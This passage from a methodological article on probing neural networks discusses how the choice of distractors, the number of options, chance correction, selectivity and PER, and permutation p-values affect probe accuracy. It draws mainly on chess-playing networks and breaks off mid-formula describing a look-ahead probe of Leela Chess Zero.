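The sets leave different shortcuts open. Random pairs of squares are a very weak test, because a probe can score above 95% using any one of the three facts. With piece-type swaps, a probe can't use the destination to find the right answer, but it can use the piece type. Random legal moves rule out legality as a shortcut, and same-piece legal moves also rule out the piece type, but a probe that can tell only the destination still does very well on both. This last result is a problem if the researcher wants to show that the layer encodes complete moves, but not if she wants to show that it carries information about the best move beyond its piece type.

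Real chess networks make these shortcuts plausible. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a chess network's accuracy on legal moves became almost perfect during training, with most of the improvement near the start. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used linear probes to identify the piece on each square almost without error. A probe of such a network may therefore have easy access to legality and piece types, even if the layer doesn't encode the best move.

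The formula can be inaccurate when q varies between positions. If no other legal move uses the right piece type in half of the positions, and half of the other legal moves do in the remaining positions, the average q is still 0.25. But the piece-type probe scores 100% in the first group and 46.9% in the second, for an average of 73.4% instead of 68.4%. Because the formula is convex in q, using the average q always underestimates accuracy when q varies. It's safer to compute the accuracy for each position and then average.

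Independent draws can also repeat a distractor. Piece-type swaps have only five possible distractors, so three independent draws include a repeat 52% of the time. Because the true move never appears twice, a scorer that ignores the chessboard, rejects any repeated option and guesses among the rest is right 40% of the time. Drawing without replacement removes this cue and lowers the legality probe's score from 73.8% to 70%.

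### What the best possible scorer learns

The table describes probes with one fact each, but a trained probe will use whatever helps. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) set out the theory for any choice of distractors. Write t(x) for the probability that x is the true answer, given the activations, and d(x) for the probability of drawing x as a distractor. The best scorer gives each option a score proportional to

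t(x) / d(x).

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived this ratio with Bayes' rule for a method that trains networks to recognise the true continuation of a recording, image or text. Suppose the options are x₁ to x_N and each is equally likely to be in the true answer's place. The probability of getting this list with xᵢ as the true answer is t(xᵢ) multiplied by d(xⱼ) for every other option. Dividing by the product of all the d values leaves t(xᵢ)/d(xᵢ), so

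P(xᵢ is true) = [t(xᵢ)/d(xᵢ)] / Σ [t(xⱼ)/d(xⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all N options.

A probe trained with distractors learns how true answers differ from those distractors, which can be quite different from what makes an answer true. For example, suppose a probe is trained to identify the best move in a game, and captures are four times as common among best moves as among the distractors. The probe can then improve its accuracy by scoring captures higher, even when the activations provide no other information. This advantage disappears if captures are equally common in both groups.

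Training fixes the ratio only for options that occur as distractors. If every distractor is legal, the probe is never trained to reject illegal moves, and it may well score some of them above the best legal one. This does no harm on a test with only legal options, but the researcher can't use the probe's scores to pick a move from all 4,032 pairs.

### Beating chance without the activations

Random legal moves can be unfair distractors because they differ systematically from best moves, even though White could play any of them. Suppose that 40% of best moves are captures but only 10% of random legal moves are, and that the notation shows which moves are captures. An answer-only baseline can then beat chance by choosing a capture whenever there is one and guessing otherwise.

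When the true move is a capture, the formula with q = 0.1 gives this baseline an accuracy of 86.0%. When it isn't, the baseline can be right only if none of the three distractors is a capture, which happens 72.9% of the time, and then it has a one-in-four chance. Its overall accuracy is

0.4 × 86.0% + 0.6 × 72.9% × 1/4 = 45.3%.

A probe that scored 50% on these questions would be 25 points above chance but less than 5 points above a rule that uses neither the board nor the network. Captures are only one such cue. Best moves may also travel further than random legal moves, or end nearer the enemy king. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), even probes of a randomly initialised network did notably better on the squares of the first two moves than on those of later moves, possibly because of common move patterns, as the paper suggests.

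One remedy is to draw distractors from the true answers to other questions, so that both have the same overall distribution. Each option is then as probable under the true-answer distribution as under the distractor distribution, so a scorer that sees only the options, without the activations, cannot beat chance. Van den Oord and colleagues assume distractors of this kind. In chess, though, the best moves from other positions will mostly be illegal on the current board, so a probe can again reject most distractors just because they are illegal.

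A better compromise is to draw distractors from the legal moves but choose captures more often, so that they make up 40% of the distractors. The capture rule then scores exactly 25%, provided that legal captures are available often enough. In a position without any, every distractor is a non-capture, and mixing such positions with others can leave new cues in the combination of options. The researcher should therefore train an answer-only baseline on the finished questions instead of assuming that the sampling weights worked.

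Distractors made by altering the true answer carry a similar risk. If a researcher creates three wrong squares by moving one step from the true square in different directions, the true square is often the only one next to all the others. A scorer could then do well by picking the most central option. Piece-type swaps avoid this cue because no piece type is "between" the others.

### Information and the number of options

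Cross-entropy on this type of question also gives a bound on mutual information. Van den Oord and colleagues call the cross-entropy loss InfoNCE, after an older method called noise-contrastive estimation. If L is its average value in bits and there are N options,

I(X; H) ≥ log₂ N − L,

where X is the true answer and H the representation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) claims the first proof. As an example, a probe with an average loss of 0.8 bits on four-option questions shows that the representation carries at least 1.2 bits about the answer.

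The bound holds when the distractors come from the overall distribution of true answers. With any other fixed distribution d, the most that log₂ N − L can estimate is

I(X; H) + KL(p ‖ d),

where p is the overall distribution of true answers and KL(p ‖ d) measures how much it differs from d. The second term has nothing to do with the activations. In the capture example, the difference in capture rates alone contributes 0.4 × log₂ 4 + 0.6 × log₂(2/3), or about 0.45 bits. A researcher who used random legal moves and reported log₂ N − L as mutual information could therefore credit the network with information that is available from the notation.

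The estimate can never exceed log₂ N, because the loss can't be negative. With four options, no probe of any network can show more than 2 bits, although it takes almost 5 bits to pick one move out of 30. It usually falls short even of this limit. Ryu and colleagues prove that when the divergence between true answers and distractors is D bits, log₂ N − L is at most

D − log₂((2ᴰ − 1)/N + 1).

If D is 2 bits, a test with 4 options can show at most 1.19 bits, and one with 64 options at most 1.93 bits. They conclude that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. With the right distractors it is still a valid lower bound, so a high value is informative, but a low value may only reflect the small number of options.

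Accuracy depends on the number of options in a different way. The ideal scorer stays the same however many distractors there are, as van den Oord and colleagues point out, but shortcuts lose accuracy at very different rates:

| Options | Chance | Piece-type probe, random legal moves | Legality probe, random pairs of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 68.4% | 98.9% |
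| 10 | 10% | 37.7% | 96.7% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 89.9% |

Adding options makes the piece-type shortcut much less accurate, but its score stays well above chance. With many options, it approaches 1/q times chance, or four times chance. Adding options hardly affects the legality shortcut on random pairs, because almost every extra distractor is also illegal. Changing the kind of distractor is therefore far more effective than adding more of the same kind, since one legal distractor is enough to bring the legality probe down to chance.

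Comparisons between tests with different numbers of options also need a correction for chance. *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024) reports that language models became less accurate as the number of candidate moves increased. Some of this decline was inevitable, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more candidates. With three candidates, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and GPT-4o's four scores ranged from 38.5% to 49.5%.

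A researcher can avoid sampling distractors by scoring every legal move. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) did this with a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, so that the results wouldn't depend on the choice of candidates. Given only the position, the model ranked the reference move first 16% to 18% of the time. Guessing among 30 moves would succeed about 3% of the time, but the piece-type shortcut alone would reach about 13% in the constructed example. Even when every legal move is scored, a model can still use cues that distinguish good moves from legal moves in general.

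### Matched distractors

A matched distractor shares a chosen attribute with the true answer. Same-piece legal moves match both legality and piece type. If A is the matched attribute and the distractors follow the distribution of true answers with that value of A, the bound becomes

I(X; H | A) ≥ log₂ N − L.

The left-hand side is the information that the representation adds about the answer once the attribute is known. Because the answer determines its own attribute, the total information splits into two parts:

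I(X; H) = I(A; H) + I(X; H | A).

Matching removes the first part, the piece type, from the test. With the earlier mix of best moves, a layer that revealed only the piece type would carry 2.32 bits about the best move. On matched questions, none of those bits would help the probe pick the right answer, and it would score 25%.

Random legal moves by the same piece don't follow the distribution of best moves by that piece, so the bound doesn't apply to them exactly, but they still prevent a probe from using the piece type to pick the answer. If a probe scores 80% against random legal moves and 60% against same-piece legal moves, the 60% can't come from the piece type alone. Some of it may come from captures or other features of good moves by that piece. The researcher could choose wrong answers that match the best move on those features too.

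Each additional property that distractors must share with the correct answer leaves fewer possible distractors. In chess, for example, if the best move is a king move and the king has only one other legal move, an experimenter can't find three different distractors that move the same piece. Dropping such positions skews the dataset toward positions where the moving piece has more legal moves. The experimenter should report how many positions they dropped, and compare matched and unmatched distractors on the positions that remain.

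Wrong answers for an attribute like legality can also resemble the right ones more or less closely. An illegal move may be absurd, such as a rook moving diagonally, or it may break only one rule. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false claims by language models, includes questions about whether a capture is legal. Its illegal examples are biased towards captures by pinned pieces, which follow the normal rules for moving the piece but would expose the player's own king. A probe that detects only how each piece moves would reject a diagonal rook move but accept many of these captures. The captures would therefore be much better distractors than absurd moves for testing whether a layer represents legality itself.

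The opposite strategy is to match everything except the attribute of interest, which isolates that attribute's effect. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu et al., 2026) uses it to test whether documents on the same topic distract question-answering language models more than unrelated ones do. Its distractors are irrelevant documents placed beside the one that contains the answer, rather than wrong answers to choose from, but the design problem is the same. Randomly chosen documents might also differ in length, style or source, and any of these could explain a difference in accuracy.

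They therefore collected four documents on a similar topic for each source document, kept those of 10 to 40 pages, and checked that none contained the answer. For the random condition, they gave each question documents collected for other questions. Every random distractor was thus a same-topic distractor for another question, so the two groups had the same origin and range of lengths and differed mainly in whether their topic matched the question's.

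The benchmark has 270 questions. These are the accuracies for three models, in percent:

| Documents added | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two, same topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Two, random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Four, same topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Four, random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

Same-topic documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than random ones did, by 3.0 points with two distractors and 4.1 points with four. The difference was statistically significant when the two-distractor and four-distractor results were pooled (p = 0.016). The pattern was less consistent for the other models. Gemini did slightly better with same-topic documents than with random ones when there were four distractors, as did Grok when there were two.

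The match wasn't perfect either. The two conditions had similar numbers of pages, but with two distractors, the median amount of text was about 11% greater in the same-topic condition. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this difference from the effect of topic. They also note that a random document may happen to be on the right topic, which would make the difference between the conditions look smaller. A researcher who matches distractors in a probing experiment should measure the attributes she meant to match, because a rule such as "10 to 40 pages" can still leave the amounts of text unequal.

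### Distractors that are also correct

Hard distractors are more likely to be correct answers themselves. In many chess positions, two or more moves are almost equally good, and the engine's first choice may depend on how long it searches. If one of these moves is labeled true and another is a distractor, a probe that evaluates both correctly can only guess which one is labeled true.

If each of three distractors has a 10% chance of being as good as the marked move, a perfect judge of chess moves scores 86.0% under the accuracy formula. If closer matching raises that chance to 20%, that score falls to 73.8%. Part of the drop in accuracy from easy to matched distractors may therefore come from false distractors, and the researcher would be wrong to attribute all of it to a lost shortcut.

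Requiring a minimum gap in quality between the correct answer and the distractors solves most of this problem. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a language model on chess and tested it on questions with five candidate moves, where a chess engine rated the correct move above each of the others by at least a set threshold. This keeps moves that are nearly as good as the best one from being labelled wrong. But if the threshold is large, the distractors may be mostly blunders, such as moves that leave a queen undefended, and a probe could succeed by detecting blunders without any information about the best move. Reporting accuracy at several thresholds would show how much the result depends on the choice of threshold.

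Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of false distractors on training in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* They trained an image network to match two altered versions of the same photograph and reject other photographs, then tested a linear classifier on its activations. They ranked each photograph's distractors by how similar the network's outputs were for the distractor and the photograph, with the most similar counted as hardest. Training on only the hardest 5% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while training on only the next hardest 5% lowered it by about 15 points.

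The very hardest distractors, however, lowered accuracy when the loss's temperature was low, a setting that gives hard distractors more weight. Removing the hardest 0.1% raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3%. Most of these distractors showed the same kind of object as the original photograph, so training had been pushing apart images that belonged together. Removing only the same-class ones raised accuracy to 66.4%, while removing only the different-class ones lowered it to 63.7%. The harm therefore came from the same-class distractors, not from difficulty itself. At the default temperature, the same removals changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

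Hard distractors can also come from the network's own mistakes. A move that a chess network wrongly ranks first is by definition hard for that network. But if the researcher tests each network on its own mistakes, differences in accuracy may reflect the questions rather than the networks. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), which studies whether language models repeat a move after being shown that it failed, addresses this by using the same failed moves for every model in its main comparison. It makes these moves by altering the correct move, for example by choosing an adjacent or mirrored square, and balances them across the types of failure. It also adds randomly drawn failed moves as a control. It uses failed moves that a model itself ranked highly as a separate check and never pools them with the shared moves when comparing models.

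The same practice would suit probing experiments. A researcher who records the source of every distractor can report accuracy separately for each source and see whether a probe's errors are concentrated in one of them. Errors concentrated on mirrored squares, for example, would suggest that the layer confuses left and right.

### Training on one set and testing on another

The distractors in training shape what the probe learns, but the meaning of its score depends on the distractors in the test, which can come from a different set. Suppose a probe trained with random pairs of squares scores 98% on new questions of the same kind. The researcher then tests it, without further training, against same-piece legal moves. If it scores about 25%, the original score probably came from legality, piece type or a similar shortcut. If it scores 80%, the probe learned much more than its training required.

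But a low score on the second test doesn't show that the information is missing from the layer. The probe was trained with random pairs, which are so easy to reject that it may have learned little beyond which moves are legal. To find out whether the layer distinguishes good knight moves from bad ones, she has to train and test a new probe with same-piece distractors.

Changing the test distractors can even lower a probe's accuracy below chance. If captures make up 40% of true moves and 10% of training distractors, a probe may learn to prefer captures. If it learned only this preference and 70% of the test distractors are captures, it would be right about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A score that far below chance suggests that the probe learned a cue that favored true moves in training but distractors in the test.

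A probe trained on matched distractors can also have trouble when tested on unmatched ones. During training, it compares knight moves only with knight moves and rook moves only with rook moves, so adding 100 to the score of every knight move would change none of these comparisons. Training therefore doesn't determine how a knight move should score against a rook move, and the probe may do badly on random legal moves even if the layer clearly encodes which piece should move.

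Ryu and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in ordinary InfoNCE, where all the scores in a context can be too high or too low by the same unknown factor. A probe can then rank the moves in one position, but its scores can't be meaningfully compared between positions. They add an extra answer, "none of these", and include lists in which every option is a distractor. This fixes the scale, because the probe has to learn how convincing an option must be before it is likely to be true. In their experiments, this change made estimates of mutual information much more accurate but didn't improve the learned representations.

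The largest recent comparison of hard and random distractors comes from training an encoder, not a probe. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) wanted to detect when a language model is likely to be wrong by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much its answers disagree. This requires recognising that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, while "The capital of France is Madrid" gives a different one.

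They trained a sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, on sets of three answers. Two were correct answers to the same question, and the encoder had to make their vectors similar. The third was a distractor whose vector had to be less similar to the first. Hard distractors were wrong answers to the same question, and random distractors were answers to other questions. All versions then faced the same evaluation, over 18 combinations of a model and a dataset. AUROC here is the probability that the method assigns more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a correct one:

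| Training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hard distractors | 0.759 |
| Random distractors | 0.705 |
| No further training | 0.679 |
| Correct pairs only, no distractors | 0.650 |

Training with hard distractors improved the ready-made encoder by 0.080, while random ones improved it by only 0.026. Hoche and colleagues explain that an encoder can often separate answers to different questions by topic alone, whereas answers to the same question share a topic and differ mainly in the fact they state. The loss also falls to zero once the correct pair's similarity exceeds the distractor pair's by 0.2. Answers about unrelated topics probably reach this margin easily, after which they no longer affect training. On VizWiz, a dataset of questions about photographs, the encoder scored slightly lower after training with random distractors (0.697) than with no further training (0.705).

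This supports the idea that distractors determine which differences a scorer learns to use, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to probes. The training changed the encoder's weights, so the hard distractors improved its representations, which they can't do when the network is frozen. Harder distractors also raised the encoder's score because the evaluation stayed the same, whereas using them in both training and testing will usually lower a probe's accuracy.

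Van den Oord and colleagues found a similar effect in speech. They trained a network to recognise the true continuation of a recording among other fragments of speech, then used a linear probe to predict speech sounds from its activations. The probe's accuracy was 57.3% when the distractors came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. Voice may explain the difference, since a network can reject many fragments by other speakers without recognising any speech sounds. Matching the speaker mattered much less when the distractors could also come from the recording itself (65.5% with matching, 64.6% without), presumably because some distractors already had the same voice as the true continuation.

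## Scoring and reporting the comparison

An accuracy of 75% means more on a test with 64 options than on one with two. To put both on the same scale, subtract chance and divide by the most that a probe could gain over chance:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Guessing then scores 0% on average, a perfect probe scores 100%, and a probe that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

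The formula treats each question as all or nothing. Suppose a probe knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the corrected accuracy. Many probes have partial information instead, like the piece-type probe from the previous section, which detects only that a knight should move. If a quarter of the distractors are knight moves too, it scores as follows:

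| Options | Chance | 75% accuracy, corrected | Piece-type probe | Piece-type probe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 57.8% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 74.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |

The piece-type probe has the same information in all three rows, yet its corrected accuracy falls from 75% to under 5%. The correction removes the benefit of blind guessing, but it doesn't account for a clue helping less when there are more options. Comparisons between probes with partial information should therefore use the same number of options for each probe.

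The "chance" in the formula can be any baseline. For the earlier piece-type probe with 45% accuracy, the corrected accuracy is 34% against uniform chance but only 8% against the majority rate of 40%.

Two tasks with very different accuracies can have similar scores after correcting for chance. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained language models on chess games written as pairs of squares, so that "f1b5" means a move from f1 to b5. They tested the models' own predictions, without a probe. Given the type of piece that moved next, one model named the right starting square 91.8% of the time. Given the starting square, it named the right destination 54.7% of the time. Picking a legal square at random would be right 86.0% of the time on the first task and 19.6% on the second. Rescaled so that random picking scores 0% and perfect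 accuracy scores 100%, the model's accuracies are 41% and 44%.

The correction also magnifies noise. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the 91.8% accuracy is about 0.9 points. Dividing by 1 − 0.86 increases it to about 6 points, so those two corrected accuracies are indistinguishable.

### Probe error reduction

Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies, so it doesn't apply directly to a probe that predicts a quantity. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates and population of cities and countries from a language model's vectors for their names. For the control, they permuted the targets at random, retrained the probe, and averaged the errors over ten permutations. They then computed the probe error reduction, or PER:

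PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

A PER of 1 means the probe makes no errors on the real task, 0 means it does no better than on the control, and a negative PER means it does worse.

In classification, where error is one minus accuracy, PER equals (real − control) / (1 − control). This is the chance correction with control accuracy in place of chance. It can rank probes differently from selectivity, as these examples show. The first pair is invented and the others come from Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo, with all figures in percent or percentage points:

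| Probe | Real task | Control | Selectivity | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented probe A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Invented probe B | 95 | 75 | 20 | 80 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 37.5 |
| Dependency edges, MLP, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 | 39.5 |
| Parts of speech, linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 90.3 |
| Parts of speech, linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 90.2 |

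Probe A wins on selectivity and probe B on PER. Selectivity can't exceed 100 minus the control accuracy, so B could have gained at most 25 points and gained 20 of them. The two dependency probes also swap places. On parts of speech, the second layer's lead of 5.4 points in selectivity disappears, because the linear probe removes about 90% of the control error on both layers. (With an MLP, the second layer stays ahead on both measures.)

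Selectivity and PER sometimes rank models differently only because of noise. Liétard and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. Word2Vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word, scored 84.9% on the real task and 49% on the control, while BERT scored 85.6% and 51%. Word2Vec is slightly more selective, but BERT has a slightly higher PER (70.6% against 70.4%), a difference smaller than the rounding in the control accuracies. Both control accuracies should be close to 50%, and if they were exactly 50%, BERT would lead on both measures.

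When the control error is small, tiny differences in accuracy have a large effect on PER. For example, 99% on the control and 99.5% on the real task gives a PER of 50%. A poor control score can also make a poor probe look good. Among the six models that Liétard and colleagues compared on country populations, GPT-2 with a linear probe had the largest real error but also the highest PER (0.372), because its control error was unusually high. Comparing every model with one fixed prediction, such as the average population, would avoid this.

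PER also depends on how the researcher measures error. Halving every error gives a PER of 0.50 with average distance but 0.75 with mean squared error. Liétard and colleagues used average distance for coordinates and mean squared error for populations. On cities, an MLP probe of BERT had a PER of 0.479 for coordinates and 0.694 for population. They took results like these as a sign that a single number is easier to learn than a position on a map. However, taking the square root of the mean squared errors lowers the population PER to 0.447, which is below the PER for coordinates.

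### Repeating the random draws

Control accuracy depends on which random labels the researcher drew, so she should draw several sets and report the spread of selectivity as well as its mean. If five draws give selectivities of 24, 27, 28, 31 and 35 points, the mean is 29 and the standard deviation is 4.2. When she compares two layers, she should use the same five sets of labels for both and look at the spread of the difference in selectivity, since an unusually easy set will probably raise control accuracy for both layers.

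Redrawing only the control labels leaves out variation from the data split and from training. "Three seeds" could mean three sets of control labels, three data splits or three training runs. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes image generators that start from random noise, reports means and standard deviations over three "replicates", each with its own data subset and training run. It uses "seed" only for the starting noise.

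Shuffled labels can also provide a p-value, the probability of a score at least this good if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe this as a test of whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. If b of m shuffles do at least as well as the real labels,

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

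If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more shuffle, so its score is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 possible ranks. Of these ranks, b + 1 are at least as good as the observed one.

Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that using b/m as the p-value gives too many false positives. With ten shuffles, the real labels will beat all ten by luck one time in eleven, and b/m will then be zero. In their example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene mattered, and those p-values would stay zero after any correction for multiple tests. A researcher who tests thousands of single neurons faces the same problem.

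With the correct formula, ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, however good the probe is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. A researcher who tests 24 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 24 needs at least 479 shuffles per layer. The number of distinct labellings can also limit the p-value. If she has ten games, five with each label, and can only exchange labels between whole games, there are 252 possible arrangements, so even thousands of shuffles won't bring the true p-value below 1/252.

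As in the test for leaks, every shuffle has to repeat the whole analysis. A researcher who reports the best of 24 layers must retrain the probes and pick the best layer again for each shuffle. In simulations with no real effect, *Excess Separability* compared retraining on shuffled labels with a bootstrap, which resamples the test items but keeps the fitted probe. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the bootstrap gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, and retraining gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%.

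Retraining can be fast with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Its predictions are the vector of labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations, the split and the penalty. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the matrix, so each new shuffle takes one multiplication. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles of 2,000 examples at 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

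The p-value can still be too small if the score includes an estimated baseline. *Excess Separability* subtracts a baseline computed from a random split of its reference questions, and the shuffles keep this baseline fixed. On real language models, the baseline's standard deviation across splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. Including this variation raised the paper's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

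A low p-value is also weak evidence about what the network represents. It suggests that labels and activations are related, but recognising a few common words would be enough to produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more demanding test that uses untrained networks instead of shuffled labels. The number of draws matters here too, because by the same formula a single untrained copy can't give a p-value below 1/2.

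The formula doesn't suit Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a single tag. Assigning tags this way could never have produced the real ones, which vary with context. The spread of selectivity is better to report for this task.

When the comparison is with another method instead of random labels, a confidence interval for the paired difference is more useful than two separate scores. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested whether pretrained networks help detect seizures in brain recordings from 23 patients. The best network scored 0.793, and a classifier with hand-designed features scored 0.739. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 11.2 points, so the network's advantage may not be real.

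### Squares, boards and empty space

Suppose a probe identifies the contents of 99.2% of the squares on a chessboard. If its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on about 60% of boards (0.992⁶⁴). The second figure is more relevant to a claim that the network tracks the whole position.

The probe makes 0.512 errors per board on average, so the real share of correct boards could be anywhere from 48.8% to 99.2%. It is 48.8% if no board has more than one error, and 99.2% if the errors all fall on boards where every square is wrong. Chess errors probably cluster somewhat, because a probe that misses a move gets both the old and the new square wrong. If all errors came in such pairs, and the pairs were independent of each other, about 77% of boards would be correct. The researcher should therefore count correct boards directly.

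Accuracy per square also rewards a probe for recognising empty squares. Half of the board is empty at the start of a game, and with six pieces left, a probe that always answers "empty" scores 91%. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found that their probes of chess language models became worse at identifying pieces as the game went on, but accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty.

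Balogh and Jelasity therefore also report piece accuracy, which counts only squares that contain a piece or where the probe predicts one. Suppose there are ten pieces. The probe identifies six, labels the other four squares empty, and predicts pieces on two empty squares. It is right on 58 of 64 squares, or 91%, but its piece accuracy is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Counting only the ten occupied squares would give 60% and ignore the two false pieces.

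These are their results, in percent, for linear probes of models trained only to predict the next part of a move:

| Training games | Accuracy per square | Piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| 16 million by online players | 97.0 | 91.8 |

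The correction changes the weakest model's score the most, lowering it by 24 points. It is incomplete because each probe still partly determines which squares count, and pawns remain far more common than queens.

Balanced accuracy adjusts for unequal class sizes by averaging the accuracy on each class. A probe that always answers "pawn" then scores no better than random guessing among the six piece types, however common pawn moves are. The drawback is that each example from a rare class has a large effect on the score. If the test set contains only ten king moves, classifying one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

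### Exact moves and legal moves

The rule for counting an answer as correct matters as much as the unit. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a bishop on f1 that can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, and that went to b5 in the actual game. Under exact-move scoring, only b5 is correct. Under legal-move scoring, all five squares are. These are the accuracies, in percent, for models that had to name the destination:

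| Training games | Legal move | Exact move | Exact moves as a share of legal ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 36.1 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 45.4 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

Loosening the criterion has the same effect as using easier distractors. Under legal-move scoring, the other four bishop moves no longer count as wrong, so only illegal squares remain as distractors. A model that had learned the rules but no strategy would score 100%, compared with about 20% under exact-move scoring. Chance accuracy from guessing among all 64 squares also rises, from 1.6% to about 8%, because there are roughly five legal destinations on average.

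Every exact answer is also legal, so exact accuracy is legal accuracy multiplied by the share of legal answers that matched the game, shown in the last column. Exact accuracy nearly doubled between the smallest and largest training sets. Legal accuracy grew by a factor of 1.3 and that share by a factor of 1.5, so the models improved both at following the rules and at predicting what players choose.

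A stricter test covers every legal destination. If there are five, it measures how many of the model's five highest-ranked squares are legal. The model with 97.7% legal accuracy scored 85.6% on this test. Legal-move scoring is suited to claims that a network tracks the board. Claims about predicting play call for exact-move scoring, with a baseline that is given the legal moves.

### What to report

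Another researcher can recompute a comparison only if the report includes the following:

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Sampling rule | Where the questions and distractors come from, whether distractors can repeat, and which questions the researcher dropped |
| Number of options | The full distribution if it varies between questions |
| Overlap rate | The share of held-out words, positions or people that also occur in training |
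| Seeds | Separate counts for network training, probe training, data splits, control labels and distractors |
| Splits | Their sizes, and whether they separate examples, games or people |
| Baselines | The raw score of each one, its inputs, and the examples it was trained and tested on |

The sampling rule can considerably limit how far a result generalizes. Toshniwal and colleagues tested only positions 51 to 100 moves into a game and excluded pawn moves, so their accuracies may not hold for openings or pawn moves.

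Computing chance accuracy requires the distribution of option counts, because chance is the average, over all questions, of one divided by the number of options. If half of the questions have two options and half have ten, guessing scores 30% on average. Dividing one by the average number of options, which is six, would wrongly give 16.7%.

Overlap can be hard to measure. One of Zare's datasets had no patient identifiers, so Zare split it by recording in the main analysis, and the same patient could appear in both training and test data. Zare therefore repeated the comparison on 172 recordings marked as having no such overlap. On another dataset, one network had been tested on a different sample of recordings than the other networks, and Zare doesn't treat its score as a matched comparison.

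A baseline's inputs matter because adding features can make it less accurate. In simulations with no real effect, *Excess Separability* subtracted a baseline's accuracy from the accuracy of probes with 96 activations. With 96 features, the baseline scored 65.2%, and the test gave false positives 3% of the time. With 1,200 features, the baseline scored 57.0% because its probe had more weights to estimate from the same examples. The false positive rate rose to 99%.

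If a paper publishes the options, the true answer and the probe's scores for every question, readers can apply any of these measures themselves without retraining the probe. For example, they can score legal moves instead of exact moves, or boards instead of squares.

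## Checking probes of chess-playing networks

Jenner and colleagues tested their look-ahead probe of Leela Chess Zero against a single baseline, the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe scored 92% on the trained network and 15% on the untrained copy. They didn't run a control task or probe the raw board, so the results don't show how much of the 92% a probe could get from the position itself, without the network having worked out any future move.

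### How the look-ahead probe works

Leela's network treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats the words of a sentence. After each of its 15 layers, it holds one vector of 768 activations for every square.

A puzzle's best line starts with the player's first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which counts as the third. In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4. Write t₁ for the square where the first move lands (g6) and t₃ for the square where the third move lands (h4). The probe gives each square y the probability

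Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ UᵀV h_t₁ + c),

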